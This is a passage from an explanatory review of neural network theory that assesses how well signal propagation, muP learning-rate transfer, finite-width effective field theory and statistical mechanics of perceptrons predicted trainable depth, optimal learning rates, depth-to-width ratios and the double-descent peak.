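Dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons during training, provided a harder test. Two copies of the same input lose different neurons, so they no longer stay identical, and c = 1 stops being a fixed point. The theory then implies that ξ is finite at every setting, however small the dropout rate. In the experiments, switching off 1% of neurons limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers. Dropout also separates two explanations of trainability that otherwise make similar predictions. Near χ = 1, gradients keep a stable size even with dropout but correlations between inputs are not preserved, and the trainable region matched the prediction based on correlations.

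These results cover fully connected networks with bounded nonlinear rules such as the S-shaped tanh. For the more common ReLU rule, which replaces negative values with zero, q has no fixed value at some settings, and the derivation fails.

*Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (Xiao, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) extended the theory to convolutional networks, whose shared weights form small filters. At the time, engineers could train such networks at depths of hundreds of layers only with extra components, usually residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and batch normalisation (which rescales the neurons' values during training). Xiao and colleagues used neither, and on MNIST, at depths of 10 to 600 layers, the trainable region again lay close to the predicted curve.

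Much deeper networks need more than χ = 1, which preserves the size of a small change in the input only on average, so some changes can still grow while others shrink. Xiao and colleagues prevented this with orthogonal weights, which preserve the length of any vector they act on. A 4,000-layer network with ordinary random weights was still below 60% accuracy on MNIST after 90,000 steps, while one with orthogonal weights reached 95% after 10,000.

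The theory also implied a problem specific to images, that averaging over neighbouring pixels at every layer would erase everything except uniform patterns. Xiao and colleagues therefore put all of each filter's initial weight at its centre. With this change, plain networks of 10,000 layers reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10, and took no more passes through the data than networks of 1,250 layers.

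The extra depth had little practical value because test accuracy stopped improving somewhere in the tens or hundreds of layers. A 50-layer network that kept the images at full resolution reached 89.9% on CIFAR-10. The theory correctly predicted which networks would train, but it could not predict their test accuracy.

*The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021), a guide to network design, objects that this literature never defines the "signal" that is supposed to propagate. This is a fair criticism of the wording, since a layer that makes inputs more alike has not necessarily destroyed information, and a later layer could magnify the differences again. But the recursion and the measured boundary do not depend on how "signal" is defined. Schoenholz and colleagues also offer a more concrete mechanism, in which the correlation between the gradients for two inputs decays over the same depth ξ, so beyond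 that depth similar examples no longer change the early weights in a consistent direction.

### Two infinite-width limits

Signal propagation theory describes a network at the start of training, so it cannot determine how large the steps should be. To choose the step size, theorists need to know how width affects how far the weights move during training.

Consider a network with one hidden layer of n neurons:

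f(x) = n^(−a) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(uᵢx)

All the weights u and v start at a size of about 1, and a is a choice. The gradient for each uᵢ is about n^(−a), so a step of gradient descent moves it by about ηn^(−a). Every neuron moves in the direction that corrects the output, so the n effects add up rather than cancel, and the output changes by about

n^(−a) × n × ηn^(−a) = ηn^(1−2a)

For the output to change by an ordinary amount, η must be about n^(2a−1). Each uᵢ then moves by about n^(a−1).

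With the usual scaling of 1/√n (a = ½), each weight moves by only about 1/√n, which gives the lazy regime of the neural tangent kernel. With a scaling of 1/n (a = 1), each weight moves by about 1 at any width, so the neurons can respond to different patterns after training. If a is larger than 1, the movements grow without limit. When a = 1, the untrained output is only about 1/√n, but training soon corrects this.

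Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, carried out this analysis for deep networks, considering every rule that scales each layer's multiplier, initial weights and learning rate as powers of the width. They proved that any stable rule that lets the network train leads to either a kernel limit or feature learning, never both. Among the feature-learning rules, they proposed the maximal update parameterization (muP), in which every layer changes as much as it can without the outputs blowing up.

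Yang and Hu tested the infinite-width limit of muP on two tasks that depend on learned features. One was Word2Vec, which learns a list of numbers for each word from the words around it. The other was recognising characters from a few examples, using Omniglot, a collection of alphabets. The muP limit outperformed the kernel limits and finite networks.

### A learning rate for each width

The settings in most software do not follow muP. In the standard parameterization, a network of width n has initial output weights of size about 1/√n, and all layers share one learning rate that does not depend on n. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) shows the problem with a linear network, f(x) = Σᵢ vᵢuᵢx. After one step with a learning rate of 1, each vᵢ has gained θuᵢ, where θ is a number set by the error. This adds θΣᵢuᵢ², or about θn, to the output. With 1,000 neurons and θ = 0.1, an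 output that should be near 1 jumps by about 100. Under muP, the initial vᵢ are smaller and the learning rates are 1/n for vᵢ and n for uᵢ, so the output changes by about 0.2 at any width.

An engineer could instead lower the single learning rate until the output is stable, but then other layers hardly learn. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, these layers include the word embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each word at the input.

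Most engineers train language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its own size. Each weight then moves by about η per step, whatever the size of its gradient. Take a neuron in a hidden layer with n inputs xⱼ, each of size about 1. The gradient for weight j is the error at the neuron times xⱼ, so the sign of the step matches the sign of xⱼ, up to a common factor. When the same input comes through again, the changes to the neuron's sum all point the same way:

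η|x₁| + η|x₂| + … + η|xₙ| ≈ ηn

η must fall as 1/n to keep the sum from growing with width. The initial weights can be larger, at 1/√n, because their signs are random and most of their contributions cancel.

Suppose a learning rate of 0.004 works best for the hidden layers at width 256. A network of width 8,192 is 32 times wider, so the rule gives 0.004/32 = 0.000125. With these rates, one step changes a neuron's sum by about 1 at either width (256 × 0.004 = 8,192 × 0.000125 = 1.024). If the rate stayed at 0.004, one step in the wider network would change the sum by about 33.

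The same reasoning gives the other rules:

| | Input weights and biases | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of initial weights | does not change with width | 1/n | 1/n² |
| Learning rate with Adam | does not change with width | 1/n | 1/n |
| Learning rate with plain gradient descent | n | does not change with width | 1/n |

One appendix of *Tensor Programs V* gives n for the input weights under Adam, which contradicts the paper's main table. The table is right because the first layer has the same number of inputs as the network widens.

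muP also changes the attention layers of transformers, which compare two lists of d numbers by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products. Engineers usually divide this sum by √d, which is correct if the lists are unrelated. Training makes them related, so the sum grows in proportion to d, and muP divides it by d instead.

The muP rules convert a learning rate from one width to another, but they don't determine the best rate at any one width. Yang and colleagues argue that the conversion works because a muP network has a well-behaved limit as its width grows. The curve of final loss against the rescaled learning rate approaches a fixed curve, so its lowest point must approach a fixed position. An engineer can therefore tune a small network and copy the settings to a large one.

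### Tests of transfer

Yang and colleagues first checked that the best learning rate stays nearly the same as networks get wider. They trained simple networks on CIFAR-10 at widths from 256 to 8,192. Under the standard parameterization, the best rate shifted by about a factor of ten across these widths, and the rate that was best for the narrowest network gave very poor results in the widest. The best rate barely changed under muP. They found the same pattern in transformers trained on Wikipedia text.

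They then tuned small models and used the settings on large ones without adjusting them:

| Task | Tuned model | Target model | Transferred settings | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation | 4 million weights | 40 million | BLEU 35.33 | 35.00, tuning the target directly at equal cost |
| English–German translation | 15 million | 211 million | BLEU 26.34 | 26.40, default settings |
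| BERT-base | 13 million | 110 million | loss 1.970 | 1.995, published settings |
| BERT-large | 13 million | 350 million | loss 1.683 | 1.731, published settings |
| GPT-3 design | 40 million | 6.7 billion | loss 1.98 | 2.03, original settings |

BLEU measures how closely translations match human ones, and higher is better. The scores for transfer and direct tuning are medians over repeated searches. BERT is a Google language model that fills in missing words. In the translation and BERT tests, copying settings without muP made training diverge every time. For translation, transfer did not beat the default settings, which engineers had presumably tuned heavily, but it came close with a modest amount of computation. The settings for both larger versions of BERT came from a single search on the small one, which took about as much computation as training BERT-large once.

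The largest test used the design of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Yang and colleagues searched for good settings with 467 training runs of a model of width 256, each on 4 or 16 billion tokens (pieces of text). They then used the best settings to train a model of width 4,096 on 300 billion tokens. The search used about 7% as much compute as the final run. The final model beat the original 6.7-billion-weight GPT-3 model on most benchmarks and roughly matched a GPT-3 model twice its size.

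This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two models differed in other ways that could each account for part of the gain. The rerun of the original model used a different type of attention by mistake. The muP model ran at higher numerical precision, after diverging frequently at the usual precision, and lowered its learning rate on a different schedule. Nobody searched for the best learning rate at 6.7 billion weights, so the experiment shows that the transferred rate was good, but not that it was the best. The sweeps on smaller networks test the prediction more directly.

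*Tensor Programs V* also reports that settings meant mainly to prevent overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, do not transfer well, because their best values depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. Transfer usually required the small model to be at least about 256 wide. Transfer was less accurate with activation functions such as tanh, which flatten out for large inputs.

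### Disputes over alignment

Two later studies question whether muP is the reason learning rates transfer. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett et al., 2024) examines the assumption that the changes to a neuron's sum all point the same way. If the new inputs were unrelated to the ones behind the update, most of the changes would cancel and the total would be about η√n. The learning rate should then fall as 1/√n, and the engineer in the example above should use 0.0007 at width 8,192 instead of 0.000125. Real networks may lie anywhere between these two cases, and the theory can't predict where without a measurement.

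Everett and colleagues trained tens of thousands of models with up to 26.8 billion weights, covering four parameterizations and three optimizers. All four parameterizations allowed transfer once each layer had a suitable rule for its learning rate, and the standard parameterization with such rules outperformed muP. These results contradict Yang and colleagues' argument that muP should be the only parameterization that allows transfer. They are still consistent with the broader idea that learning rates should scale with width, since the successful alternatives also adjust each layer's learning rate by a power of the width. But Everett and colleagues picked their best rule after comparing several assumptions about alignment, whereas muP is based on one assumption chosen in advance.

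*Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer in Practice* (Kosson et al., 2025) found that μP's assumptions about alignment hold only briefly at the start of language model training. The paper argues that weight decay keeps the updates comparable across widths after that.

A rough calculation shows how this could work. Suppose Adam moves a weight by about η per step in directions that vary over time. Each step adds about η² to the weight's average square, and weight decay removes about 2ηλ times that average. The two balance when the weight's size is √(η/2λ), at which point each step changes the weight by a fraction η/√(η/2λ) = √(2ηλ). With η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1, that fraction is 2.8%. At width 8,192, with η = 0.000125 and the same λ, it falls to 0.5%. Raising λ by a factor of 32 brings it back to 2.8%. Yang and colleagues had already advised keeping the product ηλ the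 same at every width. According to Kosson and colleagues, much of the benefit in long runs comes from following that advice, while muP's smaller learning rate mainly makes the start of training gentler. They could largely replace it with a longer warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate rises gradually.

This finding is consistent with the derivation of muP. *Tensor Programs V* states in a footnote that the derivation assumes a width much larger than the number of training steps. Language models train for far more steps than they have neurons in a layer, so the theory's success in long runs was always somewhat surprising. Kosson and colleagues offer the most specific explanation for it so far.

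### Why small models are wide enough

Even if the limit is right, it doesn't by itself explain why transfer works at a width of 256. The small model must be wide enough for its best learning rate to match the large model's, but its loss must still be clearly worse, or there would be no reason to train the large one. Yang and colleagues called this a theoretical puzzle and left it open.

Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, found that under muP the sharpness of the loss, meaning its largest curvature in any direction, follows nearly the same path during training at different widths, while the loss itself does not. On a quadratic loss with curvature h, gradient descent diverges if the learning rate η is larger than 2/h. The consistent sharpness would therefore explain why the largest usable learning rate is stable across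 widths, but not why sharpness converges so much faster than the loss as width grows.

Hayou (2025) proved in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* that the best learning rate for deep linear networks approaches a fixed non-zero value as width increases. In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) constructed problems in which tuning a small model saves no compute over tuning the large one, even under μP. Transfer at modest widths therefore depends on the task as well as on the scaling rule. Ghosh and colleagues conjecture that in real training, one part of the improvement in loss is nearly the same at every width and determines the best settings, while another part grows with width and hardly affects them.

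### Extending the rules to depth

Yang and colleagues also tried to transfer settings between networks of different depths, without a theory to guide them. The transfer worked for most settings in one common type of transformer and failed in another, and the best size for the initial weights changed with depth.

In a network with residual connections, each of L blocks adds its output to a running total. The argument about a neuron's inputs also applies to these blocks. If their outputs are unrelated, the total grows as √L, so each block needs a factor of 1/√L. If the outputs all point the same way, the total grows as L, so each block needs 1/L. *Tensor Programs VI* (2024) derived the first rule, while *Don't Be Lazy* (Dey and colleagues, 2025) argues for the second. It reports that with 1/√L, the best learning rate for transformers still drifted with depth. It also argues that each block's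 weights then change so little in a very deep network that the block behaves like its straight-line approximation, a version of the lazy regime inside each block. The paper's rule, CompleteP, gave stable learning rates across depths and used 12–34% less computation than earlier methods.

### What the infinite-width limit adds

The derivation above reaches muP's main rule for Adam in a few lines, by working out when a sum of n terms grows as n and when it grows as √n. Yang and colleagues derived the rule in much the same way in 2022 and left the formal version for *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023), which treats infinite-width limits for Adam and similar optimisers. An engineer can therefore get the learning rate without the theory of infinite networks, and a successful transfer supports the assumption about alignment at least as much as the limit.

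The limit explains why the best learning rate should converge as networks get wider. It also shows that the scaling rules for different layers depend on one another, which a rough estimate for a single layer would miss. For example, if an engineer rescales the learning rate but not the output weights, the best learning rate drifts with width to compensate for the error.

### Answers to the five questions

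1. Engineers already knew that very deep plain networks were hard to train and that larger models often needed lower learning rates. They did not know where the boundary in depth lay or that a change of scaling would hold the best learning rate still. Poole and colleagues published their recursion for a different purpose five months before the tests of trainability, so the depth prediction is use-novel, although two researchers worked on both papers. Yang and Hu published muP in 2020, before the transfer tests, but the rule for Adam appeared in the same paper as its tests.

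2. For trainable depth, the researchers fitted one number, the factor of 6, to their first set of results and kept it for the rest. For muP, they needed a search on a small trained network to find the learning rate, and the theory supplied only the conversion to other widths.

3. Both targets were training statistics: whether a network reaches high training accuracy, and which learning rate gives the lowest loss. Neither theory predicts what a trained network returns for a particular input.

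4. The tests of depth used digits and small photographs, with networks of up to 10,000 layers. The tests of muP included language models with up to 6.7 billion weights, and Everett and colleagues went up to 26.8 billion. These are far more realistic than the networks in the tests of kernel theory.

5. The predicted boundary for trainable depth followed the measured one closely across datasets and optimisers, and the extension to convolutional networks came from an overlapping team. Under muP, the best learning rate stayed nearly constant over a 64-fold range of widths in simple networks. Everett and colleagues independently confirmed that transfer works at scale, but they also found that other parameterizations allow it, and Kosson and colleagues dispute the reason it works in long training runs.

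## Effective field theory: predicting the effect of depth relative to width

Kernel theory and muP both start from networks of infinite width. Real networks have finite width, and the error from treating them as infinitely wide grows with the number of layers. Effective field theory is a way to calculate that error. Its formulas match untrained networks well, but there is much less evidence from trained ones.

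### A solvable case plus corrections

Astronomers can solve the orbit of a single planet around the Sun exactly, then add the pull of the other planets as small corrections. Particle physicists similarly start with a "free" theory, in which particles don't affect one another, and add the interactions as a series in powers of a small number. *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points* (2026) explicitly extends the analogy to neural networks, where the infinitely wide network corresponds to the free theory and finite width creates interactions between neurons.

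Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book that grew out of research with Boris Hanin, developed this approach most fully. Each random initialisation leads to a different trained function f, so they expand the probability of f in powers of one over the width n:

p(f) = p₀(f) + p₁(f)/n + p₂(f)/n² + …

The first term is the infinite-width limit, which depends only on the untrained network's output and its first derivatives with respect to the weights. The 1/n term also depends on the second and third derivatives. The second derivatives describe how the first derivatives change as the weights move, so the 1/n term includes changes in the neural tangent kernel during training.

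### Why the corrections accumulate with depth

The simplest example is a deep linear network, which has no nonlinear rule and no biases. Let each weight have variance C/n, and let G₂ be the average squared size of a neuron's sum. Each layer multiplies it by C:

G₂(ℓ+1) = C × G₂(ℓ)

Only C = 1 preserves it over many layers. Roberts and Yaida call this setting critical, and it plays the same role as χ = 1 in signal propagation theory. Some nonlinear rules, such as the sigmoid, have no critical setting.

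Criticality fixes the average, but individual networks still vary around it. We can measure this variation using G₄, the average of zⱼ²zₖ², where zⱼ and zₖ are the sums of two neurons in the same layer. G₄ would equal G₂² if the neurons were independent, but both take their inputs from the same previous layer, so both sums tend to be large when that layer's values are unusually large.

The next layer's G₄ is an average over all n² pairs of neurons in the current layer. A pair of different neurons contributes G₄. The n pairs that match a neuron with itself contribute 3G₄ each. The average is therefore (n² − n + 3n)/n² = 1 + 2/n times G₄, which gives

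G₄(ℓ+1) = C² (1 + 2/n) G₄(ℓ)

The first layer is exactly Gaussian, so at C = 1 the departure from independence is

G₄(ℓ) − G₂² = [(1 + 2/n)^(ℓ−1) − 1] G₂² ≈ 2(ℓ − 1)/n × G₂²

Each layer of width n adds about 2/n to a network's departure from the infinite-width limit, so the departure after L layers is about 2L/n. The series in 1/n therefore becomes a series in r = L/n, the ratio of depth to width. The corresponding quantity for six neurons is about 12r², so theorists can ignore the higher correlations when r is small.

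The coefficient 2 applies to linear networks. Roberts and Yaida found that it is 5 for ReLU and 2/3 for tanh, so a tanh network can be 7.5 times as deep as a ReLU network of the same width before it departs as far from the limit.

### A small network and GPT-3

Another way to see the accumulation is to follow the average squared sum in one particular network. Each layer multiplies it by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/n, and the factors compound. For linear networks at criticality, the typical variation between random initialisations is:

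| Shape | Depth ÷ width | First correction only | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 layers of width 12,288 (GPT-3's shape) | 0.008 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 10 layers of width 100 | 0.1 | 45% | 47% |
| 100 layers of width 100 | 1 | 141% | 250% |

GPT-3 has 96 layers but is shallow relative to its width. The first correction is almost exact for a linear network of the same shape. It is still good for the 10-layer network but fails when depth equals width.

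Roberts and Yaida distinguish three regimes of the depth-to-width ratio r. As r approaches 0, the neurons stop interacting and the infinite-width description works. When r is small but not zero, the first correction describes the network well. When r is much larger than 1, the signal grows enormously in some initialisations and dies out in others. At r = 5, the average signal in a critical linear network is unchanged, but the median is less than 1% of the average. *Criticality analysis of nuclear binding energy neural networks* (2025) applies these regimes to networks used in nuclear physics, and also requires hidden layers much wider than the network is deep.

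### Variation between random seeds

A random seed is the number that determines a network's starting weights. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, calculated how much the kernel K varies between seeds in fully connected ReLU networks. For a single input and a depth of d, they proved that

average of K² / (average of K)² ∝ e^(5d/n)

up to constant factors. If d and n grow together, the kernel therefore stays random even in an enormous network. When the layers have different widths, the sum of 1/width over the layers replaces d/n, so one narrow layer can dominate. Nine layers of width 1,000 and one of width 10 give 0.109, slightly more than ten layers of width 100.

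Hanin and Nica's paper is a set of proofs. Roberts and Yaida checked their formulas by experiment but write that they kept the results in their own "computerized notebooks", because a reader would learn little from a plot of two overlapping curves. Anyone can repeat such a check, as they say, but readers can't see which checks they ran or how wide the networks had to be for the formulas to hold. Simon and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which every major development should be "unambiguously verified in experiment".

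Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025) published a more direct test in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*. Feynman diagrams are drawings that physicists use to keep track of the terms in a series of corrections. They used them to compute the first correction to the kernel's statistics for arbitrary inputs. The results agreed with randomly sampled networks down to widths of about 20, which is surprisingly narrow for an expansion in 1/n. They also proved that for ReLU and similar activation functions, the corrections vanish when the kernel compares an input with itself. This fits Hanin and Nica's exact formula for the average kernel at a single input, which doesn't depend on width.

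These are tests of the starting kernel. They don't show that the theory predicts how much finished networks differ from seed to seed.

### Feature learning as a finite-width effect

In the lazy regime, an infinitely wide network keeps its initial kernel. Hanin and Nica calculated how much the first training step changes the kernel at finite width. For one training example, squared loss and n₀ input values, the average change relative to the kernel's size is proportional to

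d²/(n n₀) × e^(5d/n)

times the learning rate. The kernel itself grows in proportion to d, so an engineer who wants each step to change the output by a fixed amount must divide the learning rate by d. The relative change is then proportional to d/n when d/n is small. Hanin and Nica conjectured that there is a "weak feature learning" regime, in which d/n is small enough for stable training but large enough for the kernel to adapt to the data.

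Even infinitely wide networks learn features under muP, so the depth-to-width ratio is not the only source of feature learning. GPT-3's ratio of 0.008 therefore does not imply that its representations barely changed during training, which would be hard to believe of a language model.

Yaida (2022), in *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies*, connected the two scalings by requiring that signals neither explode nor vanish and that every layer contribute equally to learning. These conditions leave one number free, s, which runs from 0 for the neural tangent scaling to 1 for muP. In the one-hidden-layer example used earlier for muP, s = 2a − 1, and each weight moves by about n^(−(1−s)/2) during training. At a width of n = 10,000, that is 0.01 for s = 0, 0.1 for s = ½ and 1 for s = 1. Yaida's principles don't determine which value of s works best, and he left that to experiment.

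In *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization*, Dinan, Yaida and Zhang (2023) compared three theoretical scalings with the standard settings by training an image transformer with 86 million weights and a width of 768 on ImageNet. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each scaling, then trained with three seeds. The halfway scaling, s = ½, gave the highest accuracy. The neural tangent scaling also beat the standard settings, while muP did worst of the four. All three theoretical scalings reduced the number of spikes during training.

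This is weak evidence about s, because a rule for changing widths has to be tested at several widths. Dinan and colleagues also traced almost all of the neural tangent scaling's advantage over the standard settings to one change. The scaling raised the learning rate for the positional embeddings, which encode each patch's position in the image, by a factor of about 1,000 relative to the other weights.

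Their results for language, which they call "encouraging anecdata", were mixed. In a model with 405 million weights, the standard settings were marginally better than the neural tangent scaling. In a model with 2.7 billion, the neural tangent scaling learned faster early on, but they hadn't tuned either version and stopped both after 15,000 of a planned 200,000 steps.

None of this tests the predicted effect of the depth-to-width ratio, because Dinan and colleagues derived their scalings from the leading, infinite-width part of the theory and left out the finite-width corrections.

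### An optimal depth for each width

The theory's boldest prediction is that each type of network has a best ratio of depth to width. Roberts and Yaida derived it from mutual information, which measures how much the values of one group of neurons reveal about another group. It is zero at infinite width. For a final layer of m neurons split into two equal halves, they found

I = (m²/32) ν²r² − (m²(20 + 3m)/192) ν³r³ + …

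where ν is the coefficient from before: 2 for linear networks, 5 for ReLU and 2/3 for tanh. The first term rises with depth and the second eventually outweighs it. The maximum is at

r* = 4 / ((20 + 3m) ν)

For a network with ten outputs, such as a digit classifier, r* is 0.12 for tanh and 0.016 for ReLU. At a width of 100, the best depth would be 12 layers for tanh and less than two for ReLU. The 10-layer network in the table would be close to ideal with tanh and much too deep with ReLU.

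r* is best treated as a rough estimate. At the maximum, the second term is always two-thirds the size of the first, so the next terms in the series could easily move the maximum. Roberts and Yaida argue that the neglected terms are harmless if νr* is small, but with many outputs the factor of m largely cancels the effect of a small νr*. For example, the formula gives an impossible optimal depth of 0.07 layers for a ReLU language model with a width of 12,288 that chooses among 50,000 tokens.

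It is also unclear whether this is the right quantity to maximise. Some methods for learning from unlabelled data maximise mutual information, but here it describes a network before training and may have little to do with test error afterwards. The book doesn't test r* on trained networks, and neither do the later papers by Yaida and by Dinan and colleagues.

### Residual connections and normalisation

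The formulas above describe plain networks, but transformers have residual connections and usually normalise the values entering each block. According to Dinan and colleagues, this combination makes the network critical at every block, so training depends less on the initial settings.

Corrections accumulate differently in a network with normalisation and residual connections, where each block normalises its input, multiplies it by random weights and adds the result to a running total. Normalisation removes any earlier fluctuation in size, so each block adds an independent Gaussian contribution with a fixed variance. The average square of the total therefore varies between seeds by a fraction of only √(2/n), whatever the depth. For 96 blocks of width 12,288, that is 1.3%, compared with 12.5% for the plain network.

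This calculation covers only one input and linear blocks, so other quantities, such as the correlation between two inputs, may still change with depth. But it shows why L/n can greatly overstate the effect of depth in a transformer. It is also consistent with Roberts and Yaida's conclusion that residual connections raise the optimal ratio of depth to width.

Attention works in the opposite direction. It divides the width among several "heads", each of which compares inputs using its own share of the values. Dinan and colleagues found that the corrections for attention depend on the width of each head, which was only 64 in all three of their models. A transformer therefore has more than one relevant width, so a single ratio such as GPT-3's 0.008 is at best a rough guide.

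### A prediction from outside field theory

In *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020) instead studied how depth affects a transformer's ability to represent dependencies between different parts of its input. To make the problem solvable, they removed normalisation and the nonlinear functions. The simplified network is still nonlinear because attention multiplies inputs together.

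One proof shows that adding layers helps far more than adding width until the depth reaches a threshold proportional to the logarithm of the width. Below that threshold, a shallower network can match a deeper one only if it is vastly wider. Above it, depth and width help about equally. Of two networks with the same number of weights, the deeper one should therefore perform better only if it is wide enough for its depth.

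Levine and colleagues trained networks of 6 to 48 layers and found the predicted transition. Some networks were too deep for their size and did worse than shallower, wider ones. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier concluded that shape hardly mattered, though their data for networks of up to six layers showed an advantage for depth.

The theory gives the logarithmic form but not its constants. Levine and colleagues fitted those to their experiments and extrapolated to GPT-3 and beyond:

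| Model size | Actual depth × width | Fitted optimum | Fitted depth ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million weights | 12 × 768 | 23 × 555 | 0.041 |
| 6.7 billion | 32 × 4,096 | 54 × 3,150 | 0.017 |
| 175 billion | 96 × 12,288 | 80 × 13,500 | 0.006 |
| 1 trillion | – | 95 × 30,100 | 0.003 |

In this table, each doubling of the width adds about 12 layers to the best depth. A fixed r* would instead double the depth with each doubling, taking it from 23 layers to about 1,250 over the same range. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because r* is for plain networks, but it counts against using a constant ratio to design transformers. The fit supports the logarithmic rule over the sizes that Levine and colleagues trained. These didn't include the largest sizes, so their claim that GPT-3 was too deep remained a projection.

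### Answers to the five questions

1. Engineers already knew that finite networks learn features, that results vary between seeds and that very deep, narrow networks are hard to train, so the theory's general account of these is a retrodiction. The coefficients and the optimal ratio were new. The match that Guillen and colleagues found qualifies as an advance prediction in the sense of use-novelty, although the same team did the calculation and the test. Levine and colleagues also tested their own theory, and Kaplan's data had hinted at the result.

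2. The finite-width formulas need only the network's design and its initial settings. Dinan and colleagues tuned learning rates on trained networks, and Levine and colleagues fitted the constants in their depth rule to training results.

3. The best-tested targets were statistics of untrained networks, mainly the kernel's. The optimal ratio is a design setting. Dinan and colleagues and Levine and colleagues measured training statistics, and nobody in either group predicted the output for a particular input.

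4. The kernel tests used randomly sampled networks with widths from about 20. Dinan and colleagues trained transformers with up to 2.7 billion weights, but without the finite-width part of the theory. Levine and colleagues trained language models with up to 48 layers.

5. At initialisation, the first correction closely matches sampled networks, and separate derivations agree on how depth and width combine. For trained networks, these works offer no test of the predicted seed variation or of r*. Levine and colleagues confirmed the form of their own rule, but its predictions for the largest models were extrapolations.

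## Statistical mechanics: predicting learning curves and the value of discarding data

Effective field theory describes a network mainly through its width and depth. Theorists who use statistical mechanics simplify the network much further, often to a single neuron, so they can calculate how its error depends on the number and choice of training examples. Several patterns they found in these simple models later appeared in large networks, though the numbers usually did not match.

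### Teachers and students

The method requires a task with a known answer, which is supplied by a "teacher" perceptron. A perceptron is a single neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. The teacher has N fixed weights, T, and labels each random input x as +1 or −1 according to the sign of T·x. Training adjusts the N weights, J, of a "student" perceptron to reproduce the teacher's labels on P examples.

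If the inputs point equally in all directions, the test error depends only on the angle θ between J and T. The two perceptrons disagree on inputs that fall between their boundaries, so

test error = θ/π

The error depends only on the angle θ. An angle of 90° gives an error of 50%, and 18° gives 10%. Theorists therefore need to find only the overlap R = cos θ, however many weights there are. They let the number of weights N and the number of training examples P grow together at a fixed ratio α = P/N. In this limit, nearly every random training set gives the same R, so the average over training sets also describes a single run.

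Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, trace this analysis to Elizabeth Gardner's work of 1988 and to a 1992 paper by Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby. Gardner's approach is to calculate the volume V of students that classify every training example correctly. Each new example removes the students that would mislabel it. The plain average of V is misleading because a few unusual training sets can dominate it. If 99 training sets leave a volume of one-millionth and one leaves a volume of 1, the average is about 0.01, which describes none of them. Theorists average the logarithm of V instead, using an identity called the replica trick:

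ln V = limit of (Vⁿ − 1)/n as n → 0

For a whole number n, Vⁿ is the volume for n copies of the student that share the same examples, and its average is easier to compute. Theorists then extend the resulting formula to n = 0. That step isn't generally rigorous, so they check the answer by simulation. Sorscher and colleagues simulated perceptrons with 200 weights and found an excellent match with their calculation.

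Classical learning theory gives bounds on error that hold even for the worst possible data, so a bound can be correct and still lie far above the measured error. A calculated average is easier to refute, because a measurement above or below it counts against the theory.

### The error peak of 1990

A student's test error can spike when the number of weights equals the number of training examples. The formula for kernel regression gives this peak, which is part of the pattern known as double descent. Physicists had derived the peak for linear students decades earlier.

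*Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023) describes the simple model behind many modern derivations, in which a linear student predicts a number from Gaussian inputs and noisy labels. One weight is enough to show the problem. Given a single example y = wx + noise, the student's estimate of w is y/x = w + noise/x, which is far off if x is close to zero. With N weights and about N examples, there is almost always some direction in which the inputs barely vary, and the fit magnifies the noise there. For a teacher of unit length and noise of variance σ², adding up all directions gives

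error = σ²/(α − 1) if α > 1

error = (1 − α) + σ²α/(1 − α) if α < 1

not counting the noise in the test labels. Below α = 1 many students fit the examples exactly, and the formula assumes the one with the smallest weights. On that side of the peak, the result agrees with the kernel formula for modes with equal eigenvalues. On the other side the error falls quickly: with σ² = 0.1, it is 1.0 at α = 1.1 and 0.1 at α = 2.

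Belkin and colleagues made double descent famous in 2019 by showing it in several kinds of model as the number of parameters grew. In *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020), Loog, Viering and colleagues objected to the suggestion that nobody had noticed it before. They report that Vallet and colleagues demonstrated the peak on artificial data in 1989, and that Opper and colleagues gave a first theoretical result in 1990. That result was a proof that in certain settings, as N goes to infinity, the smallest-weights solution improves as soon as α moves away from 1 in either direction. In 2000 Duin plotted similar curves for real data against the number of input features. According to *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), Belkin and colleagues did mention some earlier sightings in neural networks.

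The papers of 1989 and 1990 studied linear classifiers as the training set grew. Belkin and colleagues kept the training set fixed and enlarged the model, and they also found the peak in two-layer neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees). Loog and colleagues see a close connection, because the physicists plotted error against α, the ratio of training examples to weights, and changing either number can take α through 1. But extending the result from linear classifiers to neural networks requires a further assumption, and counting weights doesn't reliably locate the peak in a deep network. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) discusses a hypothesis that replaces the count with the network's effective complexity. This is roughly the number of examples its training procedure can fit, and measuring it requires training networks.

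The peak also depends on the learning rule. Loog and colleagues note that the 1990 analysis found no peak for the maximum-margin perceptron, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest example. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) reports similar findings for support vector machines, which are closely related. Penalising large weights by the right amount also removes the peak from linear regression.

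For linear students, the 1990 derivation came a year after the experiment, so it was a retrodiction, though it had no fitted parameters. It is use-novel for modern networks, since Opper and colleagues could not have built it from results published in 2019. But it was not a forecast about those networks, and it deserves credit mainly for identifying the mechanism.

### One mode of a deep linear network

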